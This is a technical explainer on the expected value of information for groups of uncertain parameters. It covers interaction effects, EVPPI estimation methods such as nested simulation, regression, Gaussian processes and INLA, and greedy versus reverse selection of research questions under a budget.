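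If Q is the product of X and Y, the size of the remainder depends on the averages of X and Y. The shares below assume that X and Y are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Average of X and of Y | Share of EVPI from X alone | Share from Y alone | Share from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 47% | 100% |

In the first row, if the engineer learns that X is 2, they know that Q is twice Y. But Y still averages 0, so the best estimate of Q is still 0. This is true for every value of X. In the last row, both parameters are almost certainly positive, and learning either one changes the estimate roughly in proportion, so the surplus is only about 5% of the total.

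If Q is instead the sum of X and Y, each parameter is worth 1 and the two together are worth 2, whatever their averages. In the choice between two options, the interaction value of the same two parameters ranged from −0.23 to 0.047. How the parameters affect an outcome doesn't determine whether the value of learning them is superadditive, because that also depends on what the decision-maker can do with the answers.

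Correlated parameters can have subadditive values even when the loss is squared error. If X and Y each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and we want to estimate their sum, each is worth 2.25 alone, but together they are worth only 3. Repeated measurements of a single parameter can also have diminishing value, and Bikhchandani and Mamer investigate when this happens under squared error. For example, suppose a normal quantity has variance 1 and each measurement has an independent normal error with variance 1. The first measurement reduces the variance to one half and the second reduces it to one third, so each measurement is worth 0.5 alone, but the two together are worth only 0.67.

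Errors shared across the measurements usually make this worse. According to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly when the sources are positively dependent.

Sobol' indices are popular because analysts can calculate them without specifying a decision, but they measure the value of information only when the loss is squared error. Straub and colleagues compare the two measures in a version of their protection-system example where the engineer can choose any strength for the system. A stronger system costs more to build, but an overload can cost far more.

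| Parameter | Information value, share of maximum | Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter of the load distribution | 39% | 26% |
| Uncertainty in the system's strength | 47% | 30% |
| Cost of overloading | 6% | 2% |

Both measures rank the parameters in the same order. The Sobol' indices add up to only 58% of the variance, with the other 42% coming from combinations of parameters, but the separate information values add up to about 92% of the value of knowing all three. An analyst who relied on the Sobol' indices would expect a large surplus from studying the parameters together, when the actual surplus is about 8%.

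### What a diagram of the decision can show

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes for the uncertain quantities, the decisions and the payoff, joined by arrows that show which depend directly on which. Poh and Horvitz (1996), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, show that the arrows are sometimes enough to rank quantities by the value of learning them, even when the probabilities and payoffs are unknown.

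Poh and Horvitz's main result is that if one quantity is related to the payoff only through another, and the decision affects neither, knowing the second is worth at least as much as knowing the first. Suppose that rainfall upstream affects flood damage only by raising the river, and that the decision about a levee affects neither the rainfall nor the river level. Someone who knows the river level then learns nothing more about the damage from the rainfall. Poh and Horvitz also show that knowing a quantity is worth nothing if it is unrelated to the payoff once the decision is fixed. Both results also hold for groups of quantities.

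To find these rankings, they compare quantities that are next to each other in the diagram or separated only by a decision, then link the comparisons into chains. In one example with seven uncertain quantities, this produces four comparisons. Three involve the same branch of the diagram, and the fourth ranks a separate pair. The arrows do not show which branch contains the more valuable information, so an analyst would still need numbers to choose between the branches.

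The method requires that the decision not affect the quantities being compared, because nobody can learn the result of a choice before making it. If the decision affects a quantity, Poh and Horvitz first replace it with one that describes how the original would respond to each option. For example, a funder can't observe a programme's results before deciding whether to run it, but might find out what the results would be if the programme were run.

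If the diagram shows that rainfall matters only through the river level, then learning both is worth as much as learning the river level alone. The joint value therefore cannot exceed the sum of the separate values, and it is below the sum whenever learning the rainfall alone has any value. The result about groups implies that a pilot revealing only whether A and B both hold is worth at least as much as learning the two conditions separately.

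But the arrows can't show whether A and B have superadditive values. The interaction value is −5 if the programme costs 20 and 12.5 if it costs 50, yet the diagram is the same in both cases.

### Signs that a joint analysis is needed

If the EVPI is less than the cost of the cheapest study, there is no need to value any group. Otherwise, the following signs suggest that separate values could be misleading.

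- **The stand-alone values add up to much less than the EVPI.** When the programme costs 60, for example, they add up to 0 and the EVPI is 10. A sum close to the EVPI is less conclusive, because a surplus in one group of parameters can cancel a shortfall in another.
- **One option is ahead, and only several answers together could change that.** The surplus is worth pursuing only if such a combination is reasonably likely.
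- **The payoff depends on a product, a match or several conditions that must all hold.** With conditions that must all hold, the surplus appears mainly when the current choice is not to go ahead.
- **One answer affects how to interpret another.** The forecaster's competence is an example, and so is the code for an encrypted message.
- **Good news about one parameter is bad news about another that the same option needs.** This makes it harder for either answer to justify the option alone.
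- **Several choices draw on the same budget.** Research on one programme can then change whether the funder runs another, so the values may not add even if the programmes have nothing else in common.
- **Two studies measure the same thing or are likely to make the same mistakes.** Here the usual danger is that the separate values add up to too much, and a funder who relies on them will pay for the same information twice.

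## How is the value of a group of parameters computed?

When a decision depends on dozens of parameters, analysts calculate each option's payoff with a computer model. They usually draw values for all the parameters at random, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times. Health economists call this a probabilistic sensitivity analysis.

We can compute the EVPI from these runs with almost no extra computation. For each run, we take the payoff of the best option given that run's parameter values. We then average these payoffs and subtract the average payoff of the option that is best overall. The value of a group is harder to compute, because someone who learns only the group's values has to choose while everything else is still uncertain. For each set of values the group might take, we need the average payoff of every option over the remaining parameters.

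### Nested simulation

The most direct method follows the definition of EVPPI. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling algorithms*, set it out as two nested loops.

1. In the outer loop, draw values for the parameters in the group.
2. In the inner loop, keep those values fixed, draw the remaining parameters many times, and run the model each time.
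3. Average each option's payoff over the inner loop and record the largest average.
4. Repeat with new values for the group, average the recorded figures, and subtract the best expected payoff available now.

With 1,000 outer draws and 1,000 inner draws, this takes a million model runs, and the next group needs another million. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical health model in which each run has to simulate 10,000 patients, so one group would require 10 billion simulated patients.

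If the remaining parameters are correlated with the group, the inner loop must draw them from their distribution given the group's values, which can be difficult. Some analysts avoid the inner loop by setting the remaining parameters to their averages and running the model once. This shortcut is exact if the payoff is linear in the remaining parameters and they are independent of the group, but Brennan and colleagues found that even a little correlation or non-linearity can make it substantially inaccurate.

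The error can be large. Suppose the funder's programme costs 40 and B has a probability of 0.8 if A holds and 0.2 if it fails. Learning A is worth 20. An analyst who sets B to its overall average of 0.5 would get 5, because this ignores that good news about A raises the chance of B. The joint value is 24, so the analyst would conclude that the values are superadditive when they are subadditive.

Brennan and colleagues also describe UK studies from the late 1990s that computed a different quantity, the expected loss that remains after learning the group. This equals the EVPI minus the group's EVPPI, which is the last-in value of everything outside the group. For the original programme, with independent conditions, the loss remaining after learning A is 10, while the EVPPI of A is 5.

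### Too few inner draws

The inner loop estimates each option's average payoff with some random error. Taking the largest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive, so the recorded figures are too high on average. More outer draws do not reduce this bias, because each draw has it.

This matters a lot for complementary parameters. For example, the policy gains 10 if two factors match and loses 10 if they differ, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Learning either factor alone is worth 0, and learning both is worth 5. The table shows the average result of nested simulation, assuming we know that the best payoff available now is 0.

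| Inner draws | Computed value of one factor | Computed joint value | Computed interaction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 5 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 5 | 4.7 |
| True value | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The joint value has no bias here because nothing remains uncertain once both factors are known. The stand-alone values are the most exaggerated because they have the most noise in the inner loop. With too few inner draws, the surplus looks smaller than it is or disappears.

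Researchers disagree about how to divide a fixed number of runs between the loops. Brennan and colleagues' experiments suggest that fewer outer draws and more inner draws could be efficient. Goda (2018), in *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*, reaches the opposite conclusion by analysing how fast the error shrinks as the total number of runs grows. If, for example, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of inner draws, that number should grow only as the cube root of the total. Even with that split, cutting the error by a factor of 10 takes about 1,000 times as many runs, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

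Goda's result concerns very large samples, so it doesn't settle how to use 10,000 runs. But comparing groups is a particular reason to use enough inner draws, because the bias from using too few differs between groups and remains even if the analysis is repeated. Repeating the analysis only averages out random error from the outer loop.

Goda also points out that the estimate of the best payoff available now is itself the largest of several noisy averages. Since we subtract this estimate, the overall bias can be positive or negative. We can make this part of the error small by estimating that payoff from a single large sample.

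### One set of runs and a regression

Strong and colleagues' method removes the inner loop and needs no new runs of the model. In any run, an option's payoff equals its average payoff given the group's values, plus a difference caused by the other parameters. By definition, these differences average 0 for any given values of the group. We can therefore treat each payoff as a noisy measurement of that average and estimate the average by regression.

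1. Take the runs from the probabilistic sensitivity analysis.
2. For each option, regress the payoff on the parameters in the group.
3. In each run, use the regression to predict every option's payoff from the group's values, and take the largest prediction.
4. Average these figures, then subtract the average prediction for the option that is best overall.

If ĝ(d, x) is the predicted payoff of option d when the group has values x, and there are N runs, the estimate is

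EVPPI ≈ (1/N) Σ max over d of ĝ(d, xₙ) − max over d of (1/N) Σ ĝ(d, xₙ)

where the sums are over the runs. For the funder's original programme, regressing the payoff on A just means averaging the runs where A holds and those where it fails. With enough runs, the averages are close to 10 and −40, so the estimated value of A is close to 5. With two options, one regression is enough, because only the difference between their payoffs matters.

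For parameters on a continuous scale, Strong and colleagues use software to determine the shape of the curve. One approach is a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each parameter and adds the curves together. They tested this on a model of two drugs with 19 uncertain parameters, some of them correlated. The drugs differ in cost and in the share of patients expected to respond. The response is expected to last three years with either drug, but its duration is less certain for the more expensive one. In the model, a year in full health is worth £10,000. Learning the values of all 19 parameters would be worth £1,047 per patient.

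The three groups of parameters correspond to possible studies. A trial would measure the two drugs' response rates. If it also collected quality-of-life data, it would measure two more parameters, the improvement for patients who respond to each drug. A long-term follow-up would measure how long each response lasts. The table compares results from 10,000 model runs with near-exact values from a much larger calculation.

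| Method | Response rates | Response rates and quality of life | Duration of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact value | £248 | £841 | £536 |
| Nested, 1,000 outer × 10 inner | £352 | £909 | £583 |
| Nested, 100 outer × 100 inner | £223 | £797 | £502 |
| Nested, 10 outer × 1,000 inner | £233 | £474 | £302 |
| Additive model | £235 | £832 | £541 |
| Gaussian process | £234 | £830 | £541 |

With 10 inner draws, nested simulation overestimates the value of the response rates by £104, mostly because of bias. With 10 outer draws, the bias is small but the random error is large, with a standard error of £453 for the four-parameter group. The regressions have standard errors of £10 to £17 and very little bias. Nested simulation would need about 10 million runs to be as accurate.

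The other case study replaces the duration of response with a model in which patients move between responding, not responding and death over 20 periods. The near-exact values are £68 for the response rates, £587 for response rates and quality of life together, and £417 for the 12 parameters that govern patients' movements between states. The additive model gives £63, £582 and £410 in about a second. Nested simulation with 10 million runs took 1.8 hours, even though the patient model is fairly simple.

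The jump from £68 to £587 does not prove that response rates and quality of life are complements, because the quality-of-life parameters might be worth more than £519 on their own. Strong and colleagues don't give that figure. Estimating the interaction value would take three regressions on the same runs, one for each pair of parameters and one for all four. Its error combines the errors in all three estimates. If each has a standard error of £15 and the errors are independent, the interaction value has a standard error of £26, so an estimate of £20 could easily be due to chance.

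### Larger groups

An additive model can include interactions by fitting a joint surface to several parameters instead of a separate curve to each, but the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If each curve has four coefficients, a joint surface for six parameters has 4⁶ = 4,096 and one for seven has 16,384, which is more than the number of runs in most analyses. Strong and colleagues recommend Gaussian process regression instead for groups of more than about six parameters that are likely to interact.

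A Gaussian process can fit interactions between parameters without a list of them. It assumes that runs with similar values for the group have similar expected payoffs, and it estimates from the data how quickly this similarity fades as each parameter changes. The prediction for any point depends most on the runs near it. Nearness depends on all the parameters together, so the estimated effect of one parameter can vary with the values of the others, which separate curves don't allow.

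The disadvantage is computing time. Fitting the surface involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every run, so doubling the number of runs multiplies the work by about eight. With 10,000 runs, Strong and colleagues' calculation took about three minutes per group, compared with one second for the additive model.

Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations*, make this much faster with methods from spatial statistics. They first compress the group's parameters into two coordinates that aim to keep everything relevant to the payoff. Each run is then a point on a map, with its payoff as the height. They cover the map with small triangles and model the surface by its height at each corner, which depends directly only on the heights at neighbouring corners. A technique called integrated nested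 Laplace approximation (INLA) then fits the surface quickly.

Heath and colleagues compared this INLA method with an ordinary Gaussian process on groups of 5 to 16 parameters, using 1,000 runs from two health models. INLA took 6 to 11 seconds regardless of group size, while the ordinary method took between 14 seconds and nearly eight minutes. For larger groups, the INLA estimates were lower by at most 3% of the total value. Compressing many parameters into two coordinates can lose information, and they suggest adding interaction terms to the regression in difficult cases.

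Before these regression methods, most of the fast alternatives either made restrictive assumptions or worked for only one parameter at a time. For instance, an analyst could sort the runs by the parameter's value, divide them into blocks and find the best option in each block. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, explain that the result depends heavily on the number of blocks, approaching the EVPI with very many and 0 with very few. They conclude that regression is the best general method. It is also the method that makes it practical to value groups routinely.

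### Multilevel simulation

Goda's method keeps the nested loops but removes the bias. Nested simulation with a single inner draw gives the EVPI, because it picks the best option for a fully specified case. For one of the matching factors, the average result is 5 with one inner draw, 2.5 with two, 1.875 with four and 1.37 with eight, and it keeps falling towards the true value of 0. The EVPPI is therefore the EVPI minus the sum of all these falls.

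To estimate the fall from four draws to eight, we take eight inner draws and find the largest average payoff over all eight. We then do the same for each half and average the two results. The difference between the two figures estimates the fall. Both figures use the same draws, so much of the random error cancels. Later falls are smaller on average and take more computation to estimate, so it makes sense to use most of the runs on the early ones.

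This approach is called multilevel Monte Carlo. Stopping at a maximum number of inner draws leaves a small bias. Goda avoids this by choosing the level at random for each outer draw and dividing the estimated fall by the probability of choosing that level. Large inner samples are rare but get more weight, so the estimate is correct on average.

Multilevel simulation still needs new model runs for each group and a way to draw the remaining parameters given the group's values. The choice between methods depends mainly on the group's size and the model's run time.

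| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Up to about five parameters, with runs already available | Additive model with interaction terms |
| More parameters that may interact | Gaussian process |
| Many parameters, or many groups to compare | INLA, with checks for lost interactions |
| A fast model, or payoffs that a smooth surface fits badly | Multilevel simulation |

The R package voi offers several of these regression methods, and the R package BCEA includes Heath and colleagues' INLA method. People who don't want to write code can use the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information web app. Heath and colleagues had already used BCEA's method on a vaccine model with 62 inputs when Straub and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no library that would automatically value sets of about 10 inputs.

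### When the regression leaves out the interaction

Strong and colleagues warn that an additive model without interaction terms will not adequately capture parameters that interact. An analyst who uses such a model to look for complementary parameters can therefore miss them.

Suppose we fit separate effects for the two matching factors. The policy's payoff averages 0 for each form of the first factor and for each form of the second, so the regression finds no effect of either and predicts a payoff of about 0 in every run. It misses the effect of the two factors in combination, which is what makes the two answers valuable. The computed joint value is then close to 0, when it should be 5. With 10,000 runs, random error would typically make it about 0.03.

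When both conditions must hold for there to be any earnings, the additive model gives a plausible but wrong answer. If A and B are independent and each is equally likely to hold or fail, the best additive fit predicts gross earnings of 75 when both hold, 25 when only one holds and −25 when neither does, whereas the true figures are 100, 0 and 0.

| Cost of programme | True joint value | Additive joint value | True interaction value | Additive interaction value |
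|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 11.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| 40 | 15 | 8.75 | 5 | −1.25 |
| 60 | 10 | 3.75 | 10 | 3.75 |

At a cost of 40, the additive model turns a surplus into a shortfall. At a cost of 5, it turns a shortfall into a surplus by doubling the joint value, because it predicts a loss of 30 when neither condition holds and the true loss is 5.

The remedy is easy for a small group. In the software that Strong and colleagues use, the analyst replaces the formula s(x)+s(y), which fits two separate curves, with te(x,y), which fits a joint surface. For yes/no parameters, the analyst can average the runs in each combination. But ten yes/no parameters have 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 runs would leave about 10 in each. Averages of so few runs are noisy, and taking their maximum brings back the upward bias of nested simulation.

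Straub and colleagues recommend a different last step that also reduces the error. They use the regression only to choose an option in each run, then average the payoffs that the model actually produced for those choices. When the programme costs 40, the additive model still recommends running it only when both conditions hold, so the estimate is the correct joint value of 15. When the programme costs 20, the additive model wrongly recommends running it when just one condition holds, and the estimate is 5 instead of 15. Any such estimate is the value of a rule the funder could follow, so only sampling error can make it exceed the true joint value. This method doesn't help with the matching factors, because the additive model gives no useful guidance about when to adopt the policy.

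The INLA method has a related weakness when the matching factors belong to a larger group. It compresses the group to two coordinates, based on how each parameter's average changes with the payoff. Each factor is equally likely to take either form in runs where the two match and in runs where they differ, so neither average changes with the payoff. The method may therefore discard both factors before it fits the surface.

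### Why screening can discard the best group

Ten parameters form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible groups, counting single parameters. For all 1,023 groups, nested simulation with a million runs per group would need about a billion runs. A Gaussian process at three minutes per group would take 51 hours, and INLA at eight seconds per group would take a little over two hours. Twenty parameters form 1,048,575 groups, which is too many for any of these methods.

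Valuing each parameter alone, dropping those with low values, and studying combinations of the rest works only if parameters that are worthless alone are also worthless in combination. Here, this screening would discard both matching factors, as well as A and B whenever the programme costs more than 50.

It is better to compute the EVPI first, because it needs no regression and no group of inputs can be worth more than all of them together. Straub and colleagues give an example from Switzerland, where planners compared three sites for a nuclear waste repository by the risk that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The same site had the lowest risk for practically any values of the uncertain inputs, so the value of learning all of them was zero and there was nothing to gain from valuing any group.

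If the EVPI is large enough to matter, the following calculations can find many of the combinations that screening would miss.

- Value every pair. Even 20 parameters have only 190 pairs. This finds the matching factors, but it misses a programme that costs 60 and pays 100 only if three independent, equally likely conditions all hold. Learning any two of them is worth nothing, while learning all three is worth 5.
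- Calculate each parameter's last-in value by subtracting the value of all the others from the EVPI. This takes one regression per parameter and gives 5 for each of the three conditions. It misses parameters that duplicate each other. If two people hold copies of the code for a message, the second copy adds nothing to the first, so both copies have a last-in value of 0.
- Value the group that remains after screening and subtract the result from the EVPI. The difference is the most that the discarded parameters could add, singly or together, for someone who knows the rest.

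Screening does little harm in Straub and colleagues' example of three protection systems. They used 100,000 simulated runs, regressed the payoffs on one parameter at a time, and calculated how often each answer would change the choice.

| Parameter | Stand-alone value | Chance of changing the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter of the load distribution | €336,000 | 37% |
| Strength of the €13 million system | €459,000 | 36% |
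| Strength of the €15 million system | €81,000 | 7% |
| Strength of the €17 million system | €0 | 0% |
| Factor that scales the damage | €2,000 | 1% |
| Sum of the five values | €878,000 | |
| All five learned together | about €920,000 | |

The surplus is about €42,000, but the total doesn't show which parameters produce it. Even the strength of the most expensive system could contribute. That system becomes the best choice if loads are high, so its strength could matter to someone who already knows the load parameter.

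Screening looks riskier in their study of a proposed Danube flood basin with 14 uncertain factors. If future benefits are discounted at 2% a year, the basin has an expected net benefit of €6.8 million, and the factor for indirect damage is worth €215,000 on its own. At 1%, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million and all 14 stand-alone values fall to zero in the simulation.

The formula for two options with normally distributed payoffs gives a rough estimate of the joint value. The factor for indirect damage accounts for 34% of the variance in the net benefit. If the factors are independent and their effects add, the €215,000 value of learning this factor alone implies that the net benefit has a standard deviation of about €8.7 million. Learning all 14 factors would then be worth about €1.1 million at a discount rate of 2%. At 1%, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the discounted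 benefits, and the joint value is about €70,000. An analyst who saw that each factor was worth zero on its own would have had no reason to look for this joint value. The factors are not normally distributed, so these figures are only rough.

### Checking the result

Heath and colleagues describe two checks that need no extra model runs. The value of a group should never fall when we add a parameter to it, and a regression on all the parameters should give the same value as calculating the EVPI directly. In their vaccine model, the INLA estimate for all 62 parameters was 2.51 and the direct figure was 2.52.

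Comparing the additive regression's figure with the EVPI shows that the regression misses the interaction between the matching factors, since the EVPI computed directly is 5 and the regression gives about 0. If the model's payoffs include randomness that no study could remove, we should average it out first, or the two figures will differ even when the regression is good. The other check would not help here, because the regression gives 0 for each factor and about 0 for both, so the value doesn't fall when we add the second factor.

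An interaction plot can show the same problem within a smaller group. To make one, we divide the runs by the values of two parameters and plot the average payoff for each combination. The averages for the matching factors are as follows.

| | Second factor: form 1 | Second factor: form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor: form 1 | 10 | −10 |
| First factor: form 2 | −10 | 10 |

If the effects of two parameters add, moving from one column to the other changes the payoff by the same amount in both rows. Here the payoff falls by 20 in one row and rises by 20 in the other, so the regression needs an interaction term. Plotting the payoff against one parameter at a time would show no effect, because every row and column averages 0. Plotting the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted payoffs) against one parameter at a time would miss the interaction too, so we should also plot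 them against two at once.

Using a second regression method on the same runs can reveal a bad fit. In the vaccine model, the ordinary Gaussian process clearly overestimated the value of one group of 10 parameters, while the INLA estimate was off by less than 1%. To save time, Heath and colleagues had used only 500 of the 1,000 runs to set how smooth the Gaussian process should be. Using all 1,000 corrected the estimate but increased the computing time from 86 to 256 seconds.

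But two methods applied to the same runs can agree and both be wrong, because they share the sampling error in those runs. Heath and colleagues applied three regression methods to 10,000 runs of the two-drug model and valued the response rates at £274, £277 and £278. The near-exact value is £248. Strong and colleagues had obtained £234 and £235 from their own 10,000 runs. Estimates from the same runs differ by only a few pounds, but estimates from the two sets of runs differ by about £40.

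To measure this error, we repeat the simulation with different random draws and recalculate the interaction value each time. If the value is positive in some repetitions and negative in others, we need more runs before concluding that the parameters are complements. But repeating the simulation won't correct a regression that leaves out the interaction, because the same mistake will recur in every repetition.

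## Which set of questions should a limited budget buy?

Suppose a funder has four questions and can afford to study two. A and B cover the two conditions for the programme that costs 60, so answering either one alone is worth 0 and answering both is worth 10. C and D concern two other decisions, separate from the programme and from each other. Answering C is worth 3 and answering D is worth 2, whatever else the funder knows.

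A funder can miss the best set of questions by picking the most valuable question first, then whichever adds the most to those already chosen, and so on until the money runs out. Computer scientists call this a greedy method. Here, the funder picks C first. A or B alone would still add nothing and D would add 2, so the funder picks D and ends up with research worth 5, while the best pair, A and B, is worth 10.

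A budget for three questions doesn't fix this. The funder still starts with C and D, and a third question adds nothing, so the total stays at 5, while buying A, B and C would give 13. The shortfall also has no upper limit. If the programme were 100 times as large, A and B would be worth 1,000 together, and the greedy method would still choose C and D.

The funder could instead value every pair before choosing, which would reveal the value of buying A and B together, but this can miss questions that matter only in threes. In the earlier programme, which costs 60 and pays 100 only if three conditions all hold, each question and each pair is worth 0, while all three questions together are worth 5. If the list also contains three small questions worth 1 each for separate decisions, and the budget covers three questions, a funder who searches by pairs will buy the small ones and get a total value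 of 3 instead of 5.

Searching triples would find this programme but miss one with four conditions. Malings and Pozzi point out in *Submodularity issues in value-of-information-based sensor placement* that, for any q, a search that adds q measurements at a time can miss a valuable set of q + 1, and that the computing time grows rapidly with q.

### When the greedy method is safe

A measure on sets is submodular if each item adds less, or at least no more, the more items the set already contains. Let V(S) be the value of learning the questions in set S. The condition is that for every set S, every larger set T that contains S, and every question x outside T,

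V(S with x) − V(S) ≥ V(T with x) − V(T)

The funder's list violates this. B adds 0 to the empty set and 10 to a set that contains A.

In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that the greedy method gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value available for the same number of items if the measure is submodular and never falls when we add an item.

To see why, suppose the budget covers k questions, the best set is worth V*, and the greedy method has reached value v so far. Adding the whole best set would raise the value to at least V*. Under submodularity, the separate gains from its k questions add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them must add (V* − v)/k or more. The greedy method picks the question that adds the most, so each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to V*. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of V*, which is below 37% for any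 k and is 25% when k = 2.

The argument fails at the first pick from the funder's list. The gap is 10, so A or B would have to add at least 5 alone, but each adds 0.

Outside the submodular case, no general method has a comparable guarantee. *Informational Substitutes* proves that any pattern of values can come from some decision problem, as long as adding a question never lowers the value, even if the answers are independent fair coin tosses. For example, suppose a list has 20 questions and the budget covers ten. One particular set of ten is worth 1, every other set of ten or fewer is worth 0, and every larger set is worth 1. There are 184,756 sets of ten, and finding that one of them is worth 0 rules out only that set. The paper also shows that the number of checks needed to guarantee any share of the best value can grow exponentially with the length of the list, even when all the questions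 are complements.

A funder can do better by using what it knows about the structure of the problem. Krause and Guestrin (2009), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an efficient exact method for quantities that form a chain, where each depends directly only on its neighbours, such as a room's temperature at successive times. They also prove that the problem becomes intractable for only slightly more complicated structures.

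### Picking one option from several

*Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem* (Shperberg and Shimony, 2017) studies someone who must choose one of several options and can first measure the exact value of some of them. In one example, a buyer knows that their favourite wine has a quality of 8. A second wine is equally likely to be a 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and a third is equally likely to be a 4 or a 10.

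Tasting the second wine is worth 0.2, because a fifth of the time it leads to an improvement of 1. Tasting the third is worth 1. Tasting both is worth 1.1, slightly less than the sum, because a buyer who finds that the third wine is a 10 has no use for a 9.

Shperberg and Shimony prove that values are submodular in this problem if the options are independent and the favourite's value is known. The buyer will switch to a wine only if it beats the favourite and every other wine they have tasted, so each extra tasting can only raise the standard the next wine has to meet.

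The result can fail if the favourite's value is uncertain too. Suppose its quality is equally likely to be 7, 8 or 9, and the only alternative is equally likely to be 6, 7 or 8. If the buyer tastes only one of them, the alternative can at best match the favourite in expected quality, so each tasting alone is worth 0. Tasting both reveals a better alternative when the favourite is a 7 and the alternative is an 8. This happens one time in nine and gains 1, so the pair is worth 1/9. If tasting costs anything, a greedy buyer stops before tasting either, which Shperberg and Shimony call premature stopping.

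It can also fail if the options are correlated. In another of their examples, the favourite is worth 10, two alternatives are each worth 5 or 13, and a third is worth 0 or 18. Either none or exactly two of the three alternatives take their high value, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. Measuring one of the first two alternatives alone is worth 1.5, but measuring both is worth 4.75, because the two results together reveal the value of the third.

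When the favourite's value is uncertain, Shperberg and Shimony suggest running the greedy method twice, once without measuring the favourite and once with that measurement already in the set, and keeping the better result. They tested this on up to 20 alternatives to a favourite, using quality ratings from a database of white wines and random tasting costs. Running the method once averaged 99% of the best possible value after costs, and running it twice averaged 99.3%. In further tests with 20 alternatives, one run averaged about 98% and two runs about 99%.

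So the greedy method can work very well even without a guarantee. But these wines were independent options competing for one purchase, which is close to the case where values are submodular. The tests are much weaker evidence of how the method performs on questions whose answers must combine before any of them can justify a change of plan.

### Readings that share an error

Malings and Pozzi study sensors for managing infrastructure, where the greedy method can fail. In their main example, an engineer looks after two components for ten periods. In each period, the engineer can pay 20 to protect a component or risk losing 100 if its condition has drifted too far from normal.

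The sensors are precise, but they measure from an unknown reference point, so all readings of a component share the same large error. A single reading is therefore almost worthless. But each component starts close to its normal condition, so the engineer can use a reading from the first period to find the error and correct every later reading of that component.

With a budget for ten readings, the greedy method selects ten readings of the first component, worth about 120 in total, although five readings of each component would be worth about 240. It does this because, after the first reading, each further reading of the same component adds at least a little, while a first reading of the second component adds almost nothing.

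### Why information gain behaves better

Researchers often choose measurements by how much they expect to learn from them, without specifying a decision. One way to quantify this is the expected information gain, the average distance between beliefs before and after seeing the data. *On submodularity of the expected information gain* (Maio and Alexanderian, 2025) gives a short proof that this quantity is submodular in linear Gaussian models with uncorrelated errors. In these models, the unknowns are normally distributed, and each measurement is a weighted sum of them plus an independent normal error.

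Apart from a constant factor, a new reading adds log(1 + a) to the information gain, where a measures how strongly the reading responds to what is still unknown, relative to its error. If we take another reading first, the new one adds only

log(1 + a − c²/(1 + b))

where b is the corresponding figure for the other reading and c measures the overlap between them. The term we subtract is never negative, so an earlier reading can't make a later one more informative. The greedy method is therefore sure to reach at least 63% of the highest possible information gain.

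Two studies can be worth far more to a decision together than separately, even when their information gains simply add. Suppose the difference between two options' payoffs is −2 + X + Y, where X and Y are independent normal parameters with mean 0 and variance 1. One study measures X and another measures Y, each with an error variance of 1. Each study has an information gain of about 0.35, and the pair's gain is exactly the sum, which rounds to 0.69. By the formula for two options, each study is worth about 0.0005 to the chooser, but the pair is worth 0.0085, more than eight times the sum of their separate values.

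Information gain doesn't depend on whether a question's answer could change the choice. Selecting questions by information gain therefore avoids stopping research too early, but it can also lead to research that doesn't affect any decision.

### Practical ways to search

If the list of questions is short, the funder can value every set it could afford. Choosing four questions from 20 means comparing 4,845 sets, which would take about 11 hours at eight seconds each. The highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so the leading sets are worth valuing again with fresh simulation runs.

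This soon becomes impossible for longer lists, because there are more than 17 trillion ways to choose ten questions from 100. The greedy method needs only about 1,000 valuations for that problem.

Another approach starts from the full list and repeatedly removes the question whose loss matters least. Malings and Pozzi call this the reverse greedy approach. The funder's four questions are worth 15 together. Removing D lowers that value by 2, removing C by 3, and removing either A or B by 10. The funder removes D and then C, leaving A and B, the best pair. The same method finds the programme with three conditions, and it produced the set of readings worth 240.

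Reverse search takes about 5,000 valuations to choose ten questions from 100, and many of them are for large groups, which are harder to value accurately. It can also do worse than the ordinary greedy method. If the funder can afford only one question, reverse search removes D, then C, then one of the remaining pair. The question left is worth 0 on its own, while C alone is worth 3. Malings and Pozzi found that the greedy method did better than reverse search when the engineer could afford only four readings.

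They recommend trying several methods and comparing the best result with the value of learning everything. For the funder's list, the greedy choice is worth 5, while learning everything is worth 15. That gap gives the funder a reason to keep looking for a better pair, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

Malings and Pozzi also test a mixture of the two measures. It picks readings greedily by decision value until the next one would add less than it costs, then picks the one reading that most reduces uncertainty, and then returns to decision value. In the example with two components, this leads to a first reading of the second component, after which the other readings become valuable.

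In a larger example, the engineer monitors a track or pipe that can shift sideways or vertically. Sideways readings are useful alone, but vertical readings need a calibration that costs four times as much as a reading. The greedy method selects only sideways readings, and choosing by uncertainty alone neglects vertical readings. The mixture selects all three kinds of measurement. A much less restricted search improves the value after costs by only 3% and takes four times as long.

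A funder that understands its own decisions may be able to avoid most of this searching by listing questions that naturally belong together as one project. If A and B are listed as a single project that costs two units and is worth 10, that project yields 5 per unit of cost, compared with 3 for C and 2 for D. The funder can do the same with all three conditions of a programme, or with a set of readings and its calibration.

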